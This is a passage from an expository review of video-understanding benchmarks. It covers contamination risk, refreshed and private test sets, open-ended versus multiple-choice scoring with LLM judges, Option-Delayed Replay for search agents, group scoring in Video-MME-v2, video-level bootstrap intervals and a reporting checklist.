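Recent footage gave only partial protection from the start. If nearly 40% of the videos date from after October 2025, a model with training data up to that month could have seen the other 60% or so. The team considers it highly unlikely that current models had trained on the videos, but this is a judgment rather than a measured result. The protection also weakens with each new generation of models. Developers who collect data in 2027 may find all 800 videos online, along with the questions and answers.

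The preference for popular videos may add to the exposure. The median video has 355,000 views, and 84.3% have more than 10,000. People are more likely to re-upload, clip, transcribe and discuss a popular video, and each copy gives a training crawler another chance to collect it. It is unclear whether this raises scores, since Bamman and colleagues found that films with more search results were no easier for models. Benchmark makers can avoid this risk and still get good footage by having people judge quality directly and including videos with few views.

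Gemini 3 Pro's score may be biased downward because it helped to filter the benchmark, as can happen with any model used this way, but it still ranked first in the team's tests.

### Refreshing a benchmark

A benchmark maker can replace the items regularly so that leaked ones stop counting. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, automated this for MMBench, a test of still images. Their pipeline works as follows:

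1. A language model turns each task in the original benchmark into a description, including the kinds of picture that the task usually involves.
2. A program searches for new images, mostly from the past year or recent uploads. A model checks the first ten results, and if fewer than seven fit the task, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three times.
3. Other models write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for finding the answer in the image.
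4. Specialized tools carry out the plan, for example by detecting objects or reading text. A language model that can't see the image works out the answer from the tools' reports. The item survives only if that answer matches the recorded one.

An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. It produced about 5,900 items, and people who checked samples found 96% of the answers correct. At that rate, about 230 items have wrong answers, which limits how well the test can separate very strong models. The verification step may also favour easy questions, because it discards any the tools can't handle.

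Liu and colleagues compared the scores of six models on both versions to check whether the new version still measures the same thing. The correlation was 0.89, and the rankings were similar but not identical. Six models are too few to show that models with similar scores would keep their order.

The result also depended on which models built the test. Liu and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen models in place of GPT-5 Mini. These are the scores of three of the six models, in percent:

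| Model tested | Built with GPT-5 Mini | Built with Qwen models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.1 | 80.0 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.0 | 80.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4 | 82.5 | +2.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the only one of the six models whose score rose, and it moved from third place to first. The pipeline used models from the same family. One comparison can't prove that this overlap caused the change, but benchmark makers could reduce the risk of favouring one family by using several and having people review the items.

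Liu and colleagues also tested for memorization by comparing a model's confidence on original and reworded questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more confident on the original wording by 0.0118 on MMBench and by 0.0060 on the new version, and both differences were statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorized the new questions, because it came out in January 2025, before the models that wrote them existed. The 0.0060 must have another cause, such as rewording that made the questions less natural. If that cause has the same effect on MMBench, only about half of the 0.0118 could come from memorization.

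Refreshing a video benchmark would take much more work. A tool can detect an object in one image, but confirming the order of events over ten minutes of video is harder, and Video-MME-v2 needed about an hour of human work per question. New versions also make it difficult to track progress. If a model scores 60% on this year's version and its predecessor scored 55% on last year's, the difference may come from the questions. Running the older model on the new version solves this, if that model is still available.

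### Private and contamination-resistant test sets

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) discuss the drawbacks of keeping a test private in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. A trusted organisation has to run every evaluation, which limits how often developers can test and disadvantages those with little money. Companies rarely hand over their models, and if the organisation instead sends the questions to a company's online service, the company receives the test. Other researchers also can't examine the items. This matters for video, where Piercy and colleagues could correct a fifth of LVBench's answer keys only because the benchmark was public.

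Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each word piece, called a key–value cache, and uses them to write its answer. Normal training needs the original word pieces. The maker would therefore publish only the cache, one further set of internal values for the last word piece, and the correct answer in plain text. For this to work, the dataset needs three properties:

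- Irreversibility: nobody can recover the original text at a reasonable cost.
- Equivalence: a model gives about the same answer from the published form as from the original.
- Interoperability: testers can translate the published form for use with other models.

None of these is certain. Researchers have recovered prompts from caches, though the attacks work less well on the attention design that many current models use. Translation between models relies on methods that others developed for different purposes, and Al-Lawati and colleagues offer a proposal rather than a working benchmark.

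One problem with video is the size of the cache. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes. At 250 tokens per frame and one frame per second, the caches for Video-MME-v2's 800 videos would take about 60 terabytes. The strongest compression that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite would reduce this to around 400 gigabytes, but it discards over 99% of the cache, possibly including the small details that a video test needs.

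The other, more basic problem is that the cache records how one particular model processed the frames. A second model that receives a translated cache never processes the video itself, so the test would measure how well it reasons about the first model's representation of the video. A benchmark in this form could not compare the models' visual perception.

A simpler compromise is to publish some items for outsiders to inspect and keep a matching set private. Testers can then look for memorization by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Once the benchmark's maker sends the private set to a company's service, however, the maker can no longer be sure that the company's next model has not seen it.

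## Choosing the answer format, the score and what to report

Even with good items, a benchmark's maker has to decide how models answer and how a program scores the answers. These choices can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 80.6% on EgoSchema when it picks from the options, but 22.6% or 30.2% when it answers the same questions in its own words, depending on which model grades the answers.

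### The same questions without options

An open-ended question has no answer options, so a model can't eliminate distractors or guess from a short list. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEval-Pro*, converted existing items to this format. They took 5,562 multiple-choice questions from Video-MME, MLVU, LVBench and LongVideoBench, kept the correct option as the reference answer and threw away the distractors. They then removed four kinds of question:

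- questions about videos shorter than ten minutes
- questions whose options averaged more than five words, because long answers are hard to grade
- questions that don't work without options or that depend on a timestamp or subtitles
- questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right from one random frame in both formats

This left 1,289 questions about 465 videos, which last 38 minutes on average. The reference answers average 2.1 words. GPT-4o labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the score is the share it labels correct. The table gives percentage scores for the same questions in both formats. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the project page for *VideoEval-Pro*.

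| Model | With options | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.0 | 40.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9 | 27.7 |

All 21 models in the paper scored 16 to 26 points lower without options. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to name the vehicle a man rides at the start of a video. It picked "ox cart" when given options, but wrote that the man was on a horse when given no options.

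Guessing explains part of the gap. The original items have four to six options, so if GPT-4.1 either knew an answer or picked an option at random, its 64.0% score means it knew between 52% and 57% of the answers. Guessing would then account for 7 to 12 of the 23 points it lost. The rest could come from options that help a model recognise or work out the answer, or from strict grading.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between multiple-choice and open-ended scores is about 0.97, so the two formats rank models much the same way unless the models are close. Ma and colleagues conclude that a higher multiple-choice score does not lead to a higher open-ended score, because InternVL3 beats Qwen2.5-VL in one format and loses in the other. But those two models differ by only 1.5 points in one format and 3.0 in the other, and each score has a standard error of more than a point.

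The VideoEval-Pro paper reports a second reversal, in which open models beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by up to 14 points on older benchmarks but trail them by 13 on VideoEval-Pro. The answer format can't be the cause, because the two commercial models also lead when VideoEval-Pro's 1,289 questions are multiple-choice (59.5% and 63.4%, against 53.2% for the best open model). The older benchmarks must differ from VideoEval-Pro in their selection of questions or their test settings.

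The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of still images, Qwen2.5-VL lost 57 points without options on A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge, but only 12 on V*Bench, which tests small visual details. LLaVA-1.5 scored 8 points higher without options on V*Bench. Removing the options can also change the task. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) tested whether models can follow characters through long videos, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video fell from 23.3% to 2.9% without options. The open-ended version asked the model to describe each outfit in order, which is harder than recognising the right list.

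### How the grader changes the result

A program can't grade free-text answers by matching letters, so most benchmarks use a language model as a judge. Piercy and colleagues ran Gemini on their six benchmarks without showing it the answer options. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each compared Gemini's answers with the text of the correct option and rated them from 0 to 100. An answer passed if it scored at least 80, defined as "mostly correct" in the judges' instructions.

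They also tried a third method, in which a language model reads the free-text answer and picks the option closest in meaning, or none. It doesn't see the video. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended, Claude as judge | Open-ended, GPT as judge | Free text matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
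| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, the free text matched the right option 73.9% of the time, so most of the 50-point gap probably doesn't reflect a failure to understand the video. EgoSchema's options are whole sentences that summarise a clip, and a model can describe the same events in other words or stress a different part. However, the matching step may inflate this figure, because it uses the question and options, and a model can answer nearly half of EgoSchema from those alone. Matching recovers much less of the gap on Video-MME-v2, where the options seem to supply information that the free-text answers lack, perhaps the detail that separates eight similar choices.

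The pass mark moves the result even more than the choice of judge. The two judges gave the EgoSchema answers almost identical average ratings, 58.2 and 58.0, yet passed different shares of them. Piercy and colleagues recalculated the average gap between the formats for several pass marks, across six benchmarks, four systems and two judges:

| Pass mark | Average gap between multiple-choice and open-ended accuracy |
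|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 points |
| 60 | 15.2 points |
| 70 | 20.7 points |
| 80 | 29.1 points |
| 90 | 42.2 points |

They chose a pass mark of 80 before seeing these results, so they could not pick one to suit their argument, but another team could reasonably choose 70. The rating instructions also involve choices, such as giving a count that is off by one a score of 60 to 80, which means it may pass or fail.

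Judges are more reliable when they make a yes-or-no decision about a short answer. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of brief events in videos, a judge agreed with each of three people, who had not seen its decisions, on 96.7% to 97.5% of 764 answers. Most of the answers were wrong, which makes high agreement easier to reach. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 95.8% of decisions, and the people agreed with each other on 93.7%. These people saw the judge's decisions before making their own, which may have swayed them.

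A benchmark maker who wants open-ended answers should therefore write questions with short, definite answers, use a yes-or-no judge, and have people check a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The maker should also publish the judge's exact version and instructions so that others can reproduce the scores. Ma and colleagues used a single fixed version of GPT-4o for this reason, but they warn that nobody could reproduce the scores if its provider withdrew it.

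### Option-Delayed Replay

Many newer systems use an agent that searches a video in steps instead of watching it once from start to finish. The agent might look up a clip, inspect some frames and then decide where to look next. If it has the answer options from the start, it can search for evidence of each one. When asked which tool a man used, it could look for a hammer, then a saw, instead of finding out what he did.

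Piercy and colleagues developed Option-Delayed Replay to measure how much this helps:

1. Run the agent on the question without options, and save every step, including its messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.
2. Choose a point in the saved run, either halfway through or after the last search step.
3. Restore the saved messages and tool results up to that point, and add the options to the question.
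4. From the halfway point, let the agent continue searching with the options in view. From the last step, allow it only to choose an option.
5. Score the chosen letter against the key, and compare the result with a normal run in which the agent had the options throughout.

The last-step version keeps the search free of options and still produces a letter, so it needs no judge. These are the results for Gaia, an agent whose design OnDeck AI keeps private, in percent:

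| Benchmark | Options from the start | Options halfway | Options at the last step | No options, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 55.5 |
| EgoSchema | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 18.2 |
| LVBench | 82.3 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 58.7 |
| QBench-Video | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.6 | 51.6 |
| Perception Test | 80.6 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 64.1 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 41.6 |

Showing Gaia the options only at the last step brought it nearly back to its normal score. Piercy and colleagues found the same with two other agents. Across all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the last-step score was within 3.4 points of the normal one. Options therefore help mostly when the agent chooses its answer, and much less while it gathers evidence.

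The options do have some effect on the search. When they appeared halfway through, the share of next steps that looked up clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1%, and the share that inspected frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. The agent did not stop earlier or move to other parts of the video.

Resuming a saved run might itself change the answers, so Piercy and colleagues resumed some runs without adding options and found no systematic shift in accuracy. They also ran the agent from scratch and showed it the options only when it had to answer, which gave slightly higher scores than replay.

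Piercy and colleagues call the search in these runs faithful because the options did not guide it. But the model can still use any clue in the options when it makes its final choice. Gaia scored 44.4% on EgoSchema without any video, and it could use the same clues at the last step. A last-step score therefore needs a blind score beside it, just as a normal score does. Their headline result, that last-step replay recovers 79% to 100% of the gap between formats, depends on the judge's pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, the range is 33% to 100%.

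### Reading the answer from the reply

Multiple-choice scoring needs no judge, but a program still has to find the chosen letter in the reply. If the program is too strict, it can make a blind baseline too low. On QBench-Video, Gemini's blind score was 17.3% with a strict program and 50.8% with a tolerant one. Using the strict score would make the video seem to add 57 points to Gemini's accuracy, when it added about 24.

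Piercy and colleagues extract answers in two stages. A program accepts any reply that is already a valid letter and sends the others to a language model, which returns the letter of the reply's final answer. If that fails, the item counts as wrong, so an unreadable reply can't be marked correct by chance. The tester has to use the same procedure with and without the video, and should report how many replies remained unreadable.

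Changing the option labels causes a similar problem. When Piercy and colleagues numbered the options on Perception Test, Gemini still replied with a letter on 376 of 454 questions, and a program that accepted only digits would have marked all of those replies wrong. Exact matching can also mark a correct answer wrong. One LVBench question has "RACE TO RESCUE" as both options A and D, but the answer key lists only D.

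### The group score in Video-MME-v2

A benchmark can also reduce the credit a model gets from guessing by scoring related questions together. *Video-MME-v2* has four questions per video, which form a group. In a consistency group, the questions test one skill in different ways, such as counting players in one frame and counting actions across the whole video. A model that gets *N* of the four right scores (*N*/4)² for that group, so two right answers earn 25% of the credit instead of 50%.

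In a coherence group, the questions follow a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes his death, for example, they move from the visible signs of death to details that don't fit, then to his purpose and the final conclusion. Only correct answers before the first mistake count. The score is the square of their share of the four questions, according to the project page for *Video-MME-v2*. A model that gets the first, second and fourth questions right scores (3/4)², or 56%, in a consistency group but (2/4)², or 25%, in a coherence group. If it misses the first question, it scores zero in a coherence group.

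With eight options, a model that guesses has a one-in-eight chance on each question. In a consistency group, it gets *N* = 0.5 right on average. The average of *N*² is the variance plus the square of the mean:

4 × (1/8) × (7/8) + 0.5² = 0.4375 + 0.25 = 0.6875

Dividing by 16 gives 0.043, so a guesser scores about 4.3 out of 100, compared with 12.5 under ordinary accuracy. In a coherence group, the same guesser scores about 1.1. Piercy and colleagues give a chance score of 3.5 for the whole benchmark, where some questions have fewer than eight options.

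Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.1% on ordinary accuracy and 49.4 on the group score. The *Video-MME-v2* paper takes the drop as a sign that even the best models often fail to answer related questions consistently. But squaring lowers the score of any model that gets some of a group right. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are unrelated to one another, its expected score in a consistency group is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4. The table compares that with the actual scores:

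| | Ordinary accuracy | Expected consistency score if mistakes are unrelated | Actual consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The actual scores are within two points of what accuracy alone predicts, though the prediction is approximate because it uses accuracy over all groups. The consistency score therefore adds little information about these models beyond their accuracy. The paper also divides the group score by accuracy and treats the ratio, 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video, as a measure of robustness. If each model's mistakes were unrelated, the ratios in consistency groups would be about 75% and 43%.

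On coherence groups, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0, when about 30 would be expected at 66.1% accuracy if its mistakes were unrelated. Coherent reasoning may explain some of the gap, but the questions also get harder from first to last, so mistakes tend to come late, where truncation removes the least credit.

The group score gives less credit for answering from text. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 51.5 with the video and 10.2 without it. Its retained share, the part of its above-chance score that it keeps without the video, is 14%, compared with 25% on ordinary accuracy. Squaring shrinks low scores proportionally more than high ones, so the share would be lower even if the questions contained the same clues. Ordinary accuracy is easier to interpret, and benchmark makers should publish both.

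### Intervals that resample videos

A score from a finite test has a margin of error, and the usual formula for it assumes that the questions are independent. The formula gives too small a margin when several questions share a video, as in LVBench, where 1,549 questions come from 103 videos. Suppose a benchmark has ten questions on each of 100 videos, and a model gets all ten right if it understands the video and none if it doesn't. The test then has 100 independent results instead of 1,000, and the true margin is about three times as wide as the formula gives. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

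Piercy and colleagues handle this by resampling videos, a version of the bootstrap. For a benchmark with 103 videos, a program draws 103 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every question about each video it draws and calculates the difference in score between two conditions, such as Gemini with and without the video. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both conditions use the same videos in each draw, so drawing many easy videos raises both scores and has little effect on the difference.

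On LVBench, Gemini scored 43.7 points higher with the video than without it (interval 41.3 to 46.2). Delaying the options to the last step lowered the Gaia agent's LVBench score by 3.2 points (1.6 to 4.8), so the loss there is probably real. On EgoSchema the drop was 0.2 points (−2.8 to 3.2), which is consistent with no loss.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of videos, so an open-ended score with a narrow interval can still change a lot under a different judge. When the same judge graded the same answers three times, the standard deviation was at most 0.65 points, but switching judges moved scores by up to 11.9 points.

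### A reporting checklist, applied to one score

Piercy and colleagues recommend that every video result come with blind and model-free baselines, a tolerant method of reading answers, Option-Delayed Replay for agents, and an answer key checked by people. Correcting the answer key can change a ranking. Human checkers changed the correct answer on 313 of LVBench's 1,530 answerable items, mostly by rewriting its text, and on 94 of those they switched to a different original option. Gemini beat Gaia by 84.1% to 82.2% with the published key, but Gaia won by 86.3% to 84.9% with the corrected one.

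The checklist below adds the points that the other studies raise. The right-hand column applies it to Gemini 3 Pro's 66.1% on Video-MME-v2.

| What to report | Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MME-v2 |
|---|---|
| Frames, sound and subtitles | One frame per second with sound; 56.8% without sound |
| Chance accuracy | 12.5% |
| Blind score of the same model, and the best text rule | Neither in the main results; Piercy and colleagues later found 26.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 19.9% for the best rule |
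| How a program reads the answers, and how many it can't read | Missing from the definitions of the scores |
| For open-ended answers, the judge's version, instructions and pass mark | Not needed, since the test is multiple-choice |
| For agents, a score with the options delayed | Not needed, since the model answers directly |
| An interval that resamples videos | None in the main results |
| Who checked the answer key | Three rounds of review by annotators, then at least two independent reviewers per video |
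| Age of the videos and the model's training cutoff | More than 80% of videos from 2025 or later; no cutoff for the model |
| Whether the model helped build the test | Yes, as a text-only filter and to test draft questions |
| Human score, and who the people were | 94.9%, from the reviewers who checked the questions |

The missing confidence interval can be estimated. The margin would be 1.6 points either way if all 3,200 answers were independent, and 3.3 points if the four answers about each video were always right or wrong together. The true figure is probably in between, so Gemini 3 Pro's 5-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash is fairly reliable. The order of the next two models is uncertain, because Gemini 3 Flash beats ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro by 61.1% to 60.5% on accuracy but loses by 42.5 to 43.3 on the group score.

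The missing blind score for Gemini 3 Pro matters more. Gemini 3.6 Flash's blind score can't replace it, because the filter removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text. Running Gemini 3 Pro once more on the finished test, without the videos, would provide the score. The human score may also be a little high, since the reviewers had already worked on the questions and could discuss them with the annotators.

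Even so, this result is far easier to check than many that companies publish. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announce that a new search feature raises accuracy "by up to 7%" on standard video benchmarks, but they name no benchmark and give no baseline, blind score or interval. The 7% is the best case, and it could mean percentage points or a relative gain, which would be less than 5 points for a model that starts at 68%. Because the feature is an agent that searches the video, readers also need to know whether it had the answer options while it searched.
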